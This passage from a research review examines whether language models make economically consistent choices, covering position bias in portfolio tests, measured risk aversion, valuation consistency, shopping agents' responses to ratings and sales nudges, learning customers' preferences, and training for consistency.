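For reflexivity, the score is 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), where a and b are the probabilities that the model answers A and B. A model that answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time gets 0.2. For independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the score is 2/(1 + k), where k is the factor by which adding a third portfolio changes the odds of choosing A over B. If the third portfolio triples those odds, the score is 0.5.

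All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity.

| Model | Completeness | Transitivity | Reflexivity | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
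| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

In their discussion, Buchanan and Foster give 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, which overlooks their own figure of 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

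Some of the perfect scores are less impressive than others because the tests are much easier to pass by luck. A chooser who flipped a coin would average 0.5 on monotonicity. It would also average 0.5 on transitivity, because the researchers scored only cases where the first two comparisons pointed the same way, as when A beats B and B beats C, and a coin flip would get the third comparison right half the time. But the continuity test used eight steps and required only that the preference go one way at some step and the other way at another. Eight coin flips all land the same way less than 1% of the time, so a random chooser would score about 0.99. The monotonicity and transitivity scores are therefore real evidence of consistency, but we learn almost nothing about the models from the continuity result.

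### When does position decide the choice?

Buchanan and Foster's data from the seven open-weight models don't support their conclusion that the bias toward one letter has no economic consequence. They argue that models show this bias only when both letters stand for the same portfolio, so it does no harm. But they counted how often a model picked the same position before and after the portfolios were swapped, and in each of those cases the model chose a different portfolio the second time.

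| Type of question | Choices that position decided |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| One portfolio has a higher return but also higher risk | 14% |
| Estimated utilities are equal | 42% |

Position never overrode a clear advantage in 1,260 pairs of questions. If the model values two portfolios equally, it loses little by its own standards by choosing based on position. The 14% figure matters more, since an investor would end up with a different level of risk just because the portfolios appeared in the other order.

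The reflexivity and IIA scores are a poor guide to which models have this problem, because both depend on how large a model's logit gaps are in general. Suppose two models have the same preferences and the same relative bias, but the second model's logits are all ten times as large. With two identical portfolios, the first model might have a gap of 0.2 between the letters and score 0.90. The second would have a gap of 2 and score 0.24.

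Buchanan and Foster estimate how many logits correspond to one unit of utility, and this scale runs from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4. Among the seven open-weight models, a smaller scale goes with a better IIA score, except between Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. Scale can't fully explain the scores, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has a scale of 1.044 and still scores 0.802.

Gemma 4 has the lowest scores on both measures, yet position decided only 4% of its choices between higher return and lower risk, the smallest share of any open-weight model. The share was 14% for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the highest scores on both measures. For anyone relying on a model's answers, the share of choices that change after a swap is more useful than either score.

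Adding an inferior portfolio may also change how strongly the model prefers one portfolio over another without changing which one it prefers. Buchanan and Foster think this is what usually happens, and that the failure is therefore visible only when the model is nearly indifferent. GARP concerns only what a chooser picks, so a change in the strength of a preference alone would not violate it.

### How much risk do the models accept?

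To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted a simple utility function to the choices:

> V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A chooser with β = 0 looks only at the expected return, and a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. The estimates of β were positive for all twelve models.

| Developer | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 14B 0.003, Qwen 3 8B 0.003 |
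| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Haiku 0.004, Claude 4.6 Sonnet 0.005 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.004, Gemma 4 31B 0.004, Gemma 2 9B 0.008 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini 0.004, GPT-4o 0.007 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B 0.005, Llama 3.1 8B 0.009 |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 8B 0.011 |

The differences in β are large enough to change which portfolio a model picks. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 7% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has 12% and 30%. With β = 0.004, the safer portfolio has a utility of 6.4 and the riskier one 7.8. With β = 0.007, the utilities are 6.0 and 4.7. The two portfolios have equal utility when β is about 0.0056, so the estimates imply that eight of the models would take the riskier portfolio, while GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 would take the safer one.

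Buchanan and Foster describe this as variation between laboratories, but models from the same laboratory also differ. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would choose differently in this example, and so would Google's two Gemma models.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more than the choice of model. The researchers repeated the test on the open-weight models with two other prompts, one of which listed the same numbers in a more compact form. With the compact prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, a bigger gap than the one between the most and least cautious of the twelve models. Ministral 3's β fell from 0.011 to 0.004 with both new prompts, so it would no longer be the most cautious model. Gemma 4 stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 throughout. How much a measured attitude to risk depends on the prompt may therefore vary from model to model. Developers can also train a chosen level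 of risk aversion into a model, as Buchanan and Foster did with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Does reasoning make the choices more consistent?

A model that must answer in one token can't work through the numbers in writing first. Buchanan and Foster compare one-token answers to people's quick, intuitive judgments, and say these answers measure the preference a model has before it reasons.

As a check, the researchers asked four of the smaller models to explain their reasoning before choosing. Dividing the position bias by the model's scale converts it roughly into percentage points of expected return, and by this measure the bias grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the favoured position was worth about 4.5 points without reasoning and 14 with it. The bias rose from 2.9 to 8.2 points for Gemma 2, from 3.9 to 6.4 for Ministral 3, and from 1.0 to 1.9 for Qwen 3 8B, which also switched to favouring the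 other position.

By contrast, Tak and colleagues, in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that reasoning models from several families chose more consistently than models that answer directly. They tested four expected-utility axioms, completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, which all hold if a person values gambles by the average utility of their outcomes. Independence means that mixing the same third gamble into two others in equal proportions does not change which of the two a person prefers.

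Their completeness test resembles the swap in the portfolio experiment. They asked each question with the options in both orders and counted a violation if the model's choice depended on the order or if the model could not decide. Because the questions were both economic and moral, the results don't show that reasoning would remove the position bias for portfolios, but they suggest that the four small models are a poor guide to reasoning models in general.

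Reasoning may also change the preference itself. When Tak and colleagues offered a small Qwen3 reasoning model a sure amount or a gamble, it almost always took whichever had the higher average payoff, which is risk-neutral behaviour (β = 0). The one-token answers of two larger Qwen3 models, by contrast, implied some dislike of risk. The tasks were different, but a model's one-token answers may not show the risk attitude it will act on when it reasons.

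### Do a model's valuations add up?

Researchers can also ask a model to estimate how much something is worth. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such valuations agree with one another. They gave each model a short description of a customer, for example someone who mainly wants a low fare, and asked two types of question. One asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. The other presented two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them.

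Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $300 for flight X and $400 for flight Y. The flights cost $220 and $360, so the traveller would gain $80 by buying X and $40 by buying Y. These estimates favour X, and Y would have to be $40 cheaper to be equally attractive. Suppose the model is also asked to compare the two offers, and answers that Y could cost $20 more and still be as attractive as X. That answer favours Y and differs from the first estimates by $60.

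In general, if a single set of dollar values lies behind the answers, then:

> change in Y's price = (value of Y − price of Y) − (value of X − price of X)

The researchers looked for the values that came closest to fitting all of a model's answers. In the example, the best fit is $280 for X and $420 for Y, which misses each of the three answers by $20. Because a model's answers vary, the researchers asked every question 15 times and tested whether the averages were further from the best fit than chance would explain.

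Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, split into nine groups by product and customer. In every group, five of the models gave answers that did not fit one set of values. The sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, did so in four groups.

The table shows the average size of the misses as a percentage of listed prices. The last two columns cover 48 pairs of offers and show how often answers to the two types of question differed significantly, and how often they clearly favoured opposite offers.

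| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Pairs with different answers | Pairs with opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

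Most errors for flights and apartments are small enough that they would seldom change a purchase, but the errors for hotels are much larger. Qwen had the largest error for hotels but the fewest significant disagreements, probably because its answers to the same question varied more, which makes a disagreement harder to establish.

The models' answers also conflicted when a comparison was broken into steps. If Y is worth $30 more than X, and Z is worth $20 more than Y at the same prices, then Z should be worth $50 more than X. The researchers tested this with changes in travel time or floor area, dividing the same total change into more and more steps. With two steps, GPT-OSS's direct answer differed from the sum of its step-by-step answers by 8% of the average price. With 16 steps, the difference was 36%. All six models had larger errors with 16 steps than with two, though the test covered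 only four changes in time or area.

This is a much stricter standard than GARP, since a model could make choices that never contradict one another and still give dollar amounts that don't add up.

Some failures may also arise because the test assumes that a hotel room is worth the same amount whatever its listed price. But a high price can suggest good quality, and someone who has spent $1,000 on a room has less money left for other things. These effects could be strongest for hotels, where the experiment offered rooms rated 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars, each at $100, $550 and $1,000. The customer descriptions were also vague, so a model may have been unsure what the customer wanted and guessed differently each time the question changed, without having inconsistent preferences of its own.

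Ford and colleagues did not give the questions to people, whose stated values also depend on how a researcher asks, so the experiment can't show whether the models are more or less consistent than people. Still, a program that asks a model for dollar values and uses them to shop may buy something different if its programmer chooses the other type of question.

### Shopping with ratings and sales messages

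In the largest of the three experiments, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models shop in a simulated online store (*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*). Each model started with two product pages open and had to add "the best product" to the cart. It could click, scroll and switch between the pages, and it wrote down its reasoning before each action. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials.

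They used 50 pairs of similar products, with customer ratings no more than 10 percentage points apart and prices within 50% of each other. In some trials they added a *nudge*, a line of text meant to influence the choice, under one product's name. The ten nudges included "This product is a best seller!", a recommendation from the review site Wirecutter, a limited-time offer and a note that the product could not be returned. They also gave the same pairs to 30 people, who made 50 choices each.

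The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that the model or person would choose a product. Negative numbers mean the feature made the choice less likely.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Seen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | −2.0 |
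| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | −10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.8 | 9.0 | 0.7 | −35.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 88.8 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.0 |

The effect, averaged over the four features, was about 7 points for people, 13 for the least sensitive model and 31 for the most sensitive. Cherep and colleagues report that the models' responses were often 3 to 10 times as strong as people's.

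The exact multiple is uncertain. With only 30 people, the effects of ratings, prices and order were not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the true human effects could be several points larger or smaller. People also saw the products in a simpler interface than the web pages the models browsed. But many of the gaps are too large for either problem to explain. For example, a better human sample is unlikely to turn an effect of 5 points into one of 60.

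When the researchers removed some of the differences between options, the models responded more strongly to those that remained. A lower price added 93.2 points for Llama 4 Maverick when ratings were matched, up from 30.2. A nudge added 53.3 points for GPT-5 and 62.1 for GPT-4o when both ratings and prices were matched. The Wirecutter recommendation had the largest average effect.

### Which of these responses are inconsistent?

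A model can respond strongly to ratings or prices and still be consistent. A shopper who always takes the higher-rated product, and the cheaper one if the ratings are equal, has a complete ranking of all products and will never contradict it. Economists call this ranking *lexicographic*, after the way a dictionary sorts words. It satisfies transitivity but violates the continuity axiom, because no discount can make up for a slightly lower rating. The results for several models resemble this rule. Large gaps in price or rating had little more effect than small ones, as one would expect if the models' choices depended mainly on which product was cheaper or higher-rated.

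A small change to the rule would make it inconsistent. Suppose the shopper ignores rating gaps of less than 10 points, and compares these three products in pairs:

| Product | Rating | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | $10 |
| B | 85% | $12 |
| C | 90% | $14 |

The shopper takes A over B and B over C because the ratings in each pair are close and the chosen product is cheaper. But the shopper takes C over A because C is rated 10 points higher. These choices form a cycle, even though each one looks reasonable. The published effects are averages over separate pairs of products, so they can't show whether any model follows such a rule.

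The order in which products appear carries no information about them. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) say that a rational agent must ignore irrelevant context and have an orderly ranking of its options. GPT-4.1 Nano clearly fails the first condition, since it usually bought whichever product it saw first. In the original trials, order had a significant effect on only four of the 17 models. With ratings matched, or ratings and prices both matched, it affected 13, most of which favoured the product they saw second. As with the portfolios, position mattered most when the options were hard to tell apart. Choosing by position is harmless if a shopper is indifferent, but the two products in each pair still differed, so indifference can't be assumed.

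Some of the nudges are good reasons to change a choice. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price of each unit, and a product that can't be returned is worse for most buyers, so a sensible shopper should respond to both. A best-seller label or an expert's recommendation may be honest evidence of quality. But the fact that an offer ends within the hour is no reason to think the product is better. The average nudge effect combines all of these, so it can't be used to measure irrationality.

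The models' response to nudges also depended partly on what they knew about the customer. In further trials with six models, Cherep and colleagues added a sentence about the user's preferences. When it said that the user did not trust expert recommendations, those recommendations lost nearly all their effect. When it said that the user valued them highly, the models followed them almost every time and paid little attention to price or rating. The models had treated the recommendation as something a customer might care about, which is easier to defend than being swayed by any sales message. But they also let one stated preference override nearly everything else, even though a customer who mentions a tight budget, for example, may still want to avoid a badly rated product.

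## Can models learn preferences from budget choices?

Language models can learn something about a person's preferences from past budget choices, but how much they learn depends on the model and the person. In the main experiment, GPT-5 gave a typical investor good advice after seeing five choices and did no better after 125. Training can set a preference more precisely, and researchers have trained one small model to match chosen levels of risk aversion almost exactly. Andrews proposes training a language model with a penalty for a low CCEI, but nobody seems to have done this.

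### Customers with known preferences

A model's advice can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong for the person who gets it. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, tested how well a model chooses for someone else, using simulated customers. They gave each customer a utility function, calculated what that customer would buy at various prices, and showed the model only the prices and purchases. Because they knew the utility function, they could calculate the best advice for any new round.

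The task resembles the Berkeley risk experiment. A customer divides $100 between two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the one that pays. Kim and colleagues prompted the model to act as a recommendation system and listed 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 of the customer's earlier choices. They then gave the prices for 25 new rounds and asked for all the recommendations in one reply. They repeated this 30 times for each customer and each number of earlier choices.

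The prompts gave prices in dollars per unit, the kind of wording that made GPT-3.5's choices inconsistent. GPT-5 kept to the budget even though the task wasn't simplified, so it could handle the arithmetic. The experiment didn't also test prices in units per dollar, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5's choices depend on how prices are stated.

Two numbers describe each customer, risk aversion (r) and disappointment aversion (d):

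> U = w·u(larger payoff) + (1 − w)·u(smaller payoff)
>
> w = 1/(2 + d) and u(z) = (z^(1 − r) − 1)/(1 − r)

When d is 0, both payoffs count equally. A positive d gives more weight to the smaller payoff, and a negative d gives more weight to the larger one, which Kim and colleagues call elation seeking. A customer with a positive d buys equal amounts of both assets unless one costs more than 1 + d times as much as the other. The table shows the best purchases for three customers with r = 0.5.

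| Customer | Prices of $2 and $5 | Prices of $4 and $5 |
|---|---|---|
| d = −0.5 | 45.5 and 1.8 units | 20.8 and 3.3 units |
| d = 0 | 35.7 and 5.7 units | 13.9 and 8.9 units |
| d = 0.9 | 20.5 and 11.8 units | 11.1 and 11.1 units |

The customer with d = 0 buys exactly what the proportional rule would buy, the rule that GPT-3.5's own choices resembled.

Kim and colleagues scored the advice in several ways. Suppose the model recommends 30 and 8 units to that customer at prices of $2 and $5, when 35.7 and 5.7 would be best. If each bundle is plotted as a point on a graph, the distance between the two is 17% of the best bundle's distance from the origin. The loss of utility is only about 1%, and the customer could do equally well with $1.50 less by choosing the best bundle for that smaller budget. They also compared the share of units in the cheaper asset. Finally, they estimated which values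 of r and d would best explain the model's 25 recommendations and compared these with the customer's true values.

### What did the models learn?

Without any earlier choices, GPT-5 recommended putting everything into the cheaper asset, which gives the highest average payoff. After five choices by a customer with r = 0.45 and d = 0.1, close to the median person in the Berkeley experiment, its recommendations were on average less than 5% away from the best bundles.

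GPT-5 recovered this customer's risk aversion fairly well, but even after 125 choices its recommendations implied a d of about 0 instead of the true 0.1. At prices of $2 and $5, someone with d = 0 would buy 37.7 and 4.9 units instead of 35.6 and 5.7, which would cost this customer only about 0.2% of the budget. The error measure makes the mistake look much worse because it divides by the true value, so an estimate of 0 counts as a 100% error.

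To compare models, Kim and colleagues divided each model's error after 125 choices by its error after five.

| Model | Quality of advice with 125 choices instead of 5 | Estimates of r and d |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | little change for most customers, better for extreme elation seekers | r improved when it was high, d seldom improved |
| Gemini 2.5 | often worse, but better for most customers with d = 0.9 | both improved mainly when d was high |
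| Claude Opus 4.1 | better for most customers | both improved for most customers |

Claude made the most use of extra data, but these ratios measure improvement rather than accuracy, so they can't show on their own that its advice was the best. A model that starts badly can improve a great deal and still be worse than one that gave good advice after five choices and had little room to improve.

For comparison, three standard statistical methods (one averages the customer's purchases at the most similar past prices) all improved for nearly every customer. The same caution applies here, because these methods can do badly with five examples, which makes large improvements easier. Still, their improvement shows that the extra choices contained useful information that GPT-5 mostly failed to use.

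GPT-5 gave some of its worst advice to customers with little risk aversion (r = 0.2), who want nearly everything in the cheaper asset. In one printed example, the model was given a single round in which Asset A was much cheaper and the customer bought 51.2 units of A and 0.06 of B. It then recommended putting nearly everything into A even when A was more expensive, which is a mistake for anyone who prefers more money to less.

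More data didn't always fix this. For a customer with r = 0.2 and d = 0.1, GPT-5 favoured the wrong asset after 25 choices and recommended roughly equal quantities of both after 125. At prices of $2 and $5, equal quantities means 14.3 units of each, but the customer would want 48.0 and 0.8. Following that advice would be as bad for this customer as losing about 28% of the budget. The model may have averaged the past purchases without accounting for prices. About half the purchases would be nearly all A and the other half nearly all B, so the average would be close to an equal mix.

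The experiment used one fixed history for each combination of customer and amount of data. A different set of five choices could have been more or less informative, and the reported confidence intervals don't include that uncertainty. The simulated customers also never contradicted themselves as real people do, so a model advising real people would have to separate preferences from mistakes.

### Training a forecasting model on consistent choices

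A model can also learn about budget choices through *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) fine-tuned Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon. Chronos-2 takes in series of numbers, such as past prices and purchases, and predicts the next values. It is not a chat model, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about ChatGPT or similar systems.

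The training data came from 50,000 artificial consumers, each with 50 rounds and three goods. In each round, a program split the budget at random, redrawing the split if the purchase contradicted any earlier ones. By Afriat's theorem, each history that passes this check is consistent with some utility function, so the researchers could cover a wide variety of preferences without specifying any utility functions.

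They then tested the model on 154 real people who had divided a budget among three assets in an earlier experiment. Only 20 satisfied GARP over all 50 rounds, and the average CCEI across all 154 was 0.870. From each person's first 35 rounds and the prices in later rounds, the model predicted what the person would buy. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles.

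| Rounds predicted | Random bundles | Chronos-2 before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

Over ten rounds, fine-tuning improved predictions for 121 people and worsened them for 33. People with a higher CCEI were somewhat easier to predict (correlation 0.456).

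Aguiar and Kashaev attribute the gain to economic theory, but their comparison can't show whether it came from the consistency of the training data or from simpler patterns in it. The artificial consumers always spent exactly 100, so Chronos-2 may have learned from them that purchases have to fit a budget. It could also have learned that people buy less of a good when its price rises, which, as Becker showed, holds on average even for random shoppers. To find out how much GARP contributed, researchers could fine-tune a second copy on the same kind of data without the consistency check. They could also test whether the model's predictions satisfy GARP, which Aguiar and Kashaev suggest but don't report doing.

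### Setting a language model's attitude to risk

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to see whether a user could replace the model's own attitude to risk with a chosen one. In their portfolio questions, β measures how strongly a chooser dislikes risk. They trained one version towards β = 0.0001 (almost indifferent to risk) and another towards β = 0.0045.

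For each pair of portfolios, the researchers calculated the difference in utility at the target β. They then adjusted the model until the difference between its scores for answers A and B was proportional to the difference in utility. The training also penalised the model for favouring a letter, giving an answer that wasn't on the list, choosing in cycles, or changing its odds when a clearly worse portfolio was added to the list.

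The earlier choice was between a portfolio with an expected return of 7% and a standard deviation of 10% and a riskier one with 12% and 30%. According to the estimates, the original model would choose the riskier portfolio about 47% of the time, after correcting for position. The version with the higher target would choose it about 66% of the time, and the nearly indifferent version about 99%.

The researchers tested both versions on portfolio pairs that were not in the training data. The last three rows of the table are scores from 0 to 1.

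| | Original model | Target 0.0001 | Target 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Treats identical portfolios equally | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Keeps its odds when a worse option is added | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |
| Avoids cycles | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

Both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals of the measured values, given Buchanan and Foster's standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017, although they write that both lie inside. The gaps between the targets and the measured values are tiny compared with the differences between models, whose β ranged from 0.003 to 0.011.

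Training for consistency reduced some kinds of inconsistency but sometimes increased others. Both versions nearly stopped favouring options by their letter. However, the preferences of the version with the higher target formed cycles in five of 120 sets of three portfolios, more often than the original model's, even though the training penalised cycles. An earlier version with the same target and fewer penalties had almost no cycles (0.999), but adding a worse option to the list changed its odds much more (0.587).

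The test questions had the same format as the training questions, so the result doesn't show whether the new preference would persist under different wording or carry over to decisions about insurance or pensions. The wording is a particular concern for Llama, because a more compact prompt alone had almost eliminated the original model's risk aversion.

A developer who wants to check a trained preference should measure the model's choices and not just ask what it prefers. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models how much worse one error in medical diagnosis was than another, such as a missed disease compared with a false alarm. The models' stated ratios were often exaggerated compared with those implied by their decisions.

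### A penalty for inconsistency

Andrews proposes training for consistency without choosing a preference in advance. For budget choices, the procedure has three steps:

1. Generate a batch of budgets at different prices and give the model a role and a setting, such as shopping for groceries.
2. Ask the model to divide each budget.
3. Compute the CCEI for the batch and use 1 − CCEI as a penalty in training.

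Training on this penalty doesn't require people to mark answers as right or wrong, because the penalty compares the model's choices only with one another. A computer can generate as many budgets as the training needs. In the two-round example with purchases of (20, 40) and (40, 20), the penalty is 0.20. If training moved the purchases to (24, 38) and (38, 24), the penalty would fall to 0.14. Small changes in the choices produce small changes in the penalty, so training can improve the choices gradually, which a pass-or-fail GARP test wouldn't allow.

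Each batch must use only one role, since two roles can have different preferences. If the model bought (20, 40) as a retiree and (40, 20) as an athlete, pooling the two choices would produce the same penalty of 0.20 and train the model to treat both customers alike. Andrews suggests varying the role and setting between batches and including several wordings of each budget within a batch.

Andrews reports no experiment with the penalty, and Aguiar and Kashaev raise three concerns about it. It could interfere with training in unexpected ways, someone has to decide how much weight it gets, and evidence from human subjects suggests the CCEI depends heavily on experimental design. Aguiar and Kashaev instead build consistency into the training data, though they regard the two approaches as complementary.

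The CCEI may also be a weak training signal. It depends on the worst contradiction in a batch, so improving any other choice leaves the penalty unchanged. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 already average 1.000 in the two-good risk task, so their penalty there would almost always be zero. Using more goods and budgets would allow more contradictions, and Andrews suggests having a second model look for budgets that expose them. Each question should also go in a separate conversation, to meet the conditions of Andrews's proof about exact ties.

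Andrews cites two studies in which training improved related abilities, though neither involved budget choices. Betz and Richardson made language models' probabilities more coherent by training the models on their own outputs, and Qiu and colleagues improved models' use of new evidence by training them on a statistical model's predictions. Researchers don't know how existing training methods affect GARP scores. Developers commonly train chat models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, and the standard method assumes that those judgments reflect a single scale of quality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that nobody has run GARP tests on models trained with newer methods that relax this assumption.

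### Perfectly consistent bad advice

The main objection to the penalty is that a model can avoid it while pursuing a bad objective or following a trivial rule. An adviser that always picks whatever earns its owner the most commission could be perfectly consistent. An adviser that splits every budget evenly is also consistent, because fixed rules of this kind never violate GARP. GPT-5's advice to the customer with little risk aversion shows how serious this problem can be. Recommending equal quantities at every price would have a CCEI of 1, so the penalty would not correct it.

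Andrews accepts that consistency is not enough and says the penalty should complement other training signals, such as human feedback. Those signals would set the model's goals, and the penalty would make it pursue them more consistently.

The weight of the penalty partly determines whether this works. Suppose a developer minimises the error in a model's advice plus λ(1 − CCEI). One version of the model follows customers' preferences with occasional slips, and has an error of 0.02 and a CCEI of 0.95. Another always splits the budget evenly, and has an error of 0.04 and a CCEI of 1. The totals are 0.02 + 0.05λ and 0.04, so training would favour the even split whenever λ is above 0.4.

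The other signals also have to cover the same kinds of decision. If human feedback rewards polite and accurate answers but never involves dividing a budget, the training would not penalize an even split. Buchanan and Foster avoided this problem by using the same portfolio questions to train on a target preference and several consistency penalties together. A model that always answered A would have satisfied some of the penalties but not matched the target preference. Their method requires someone to specify the right preference first, which Andrews's penalty was meant to avoid.
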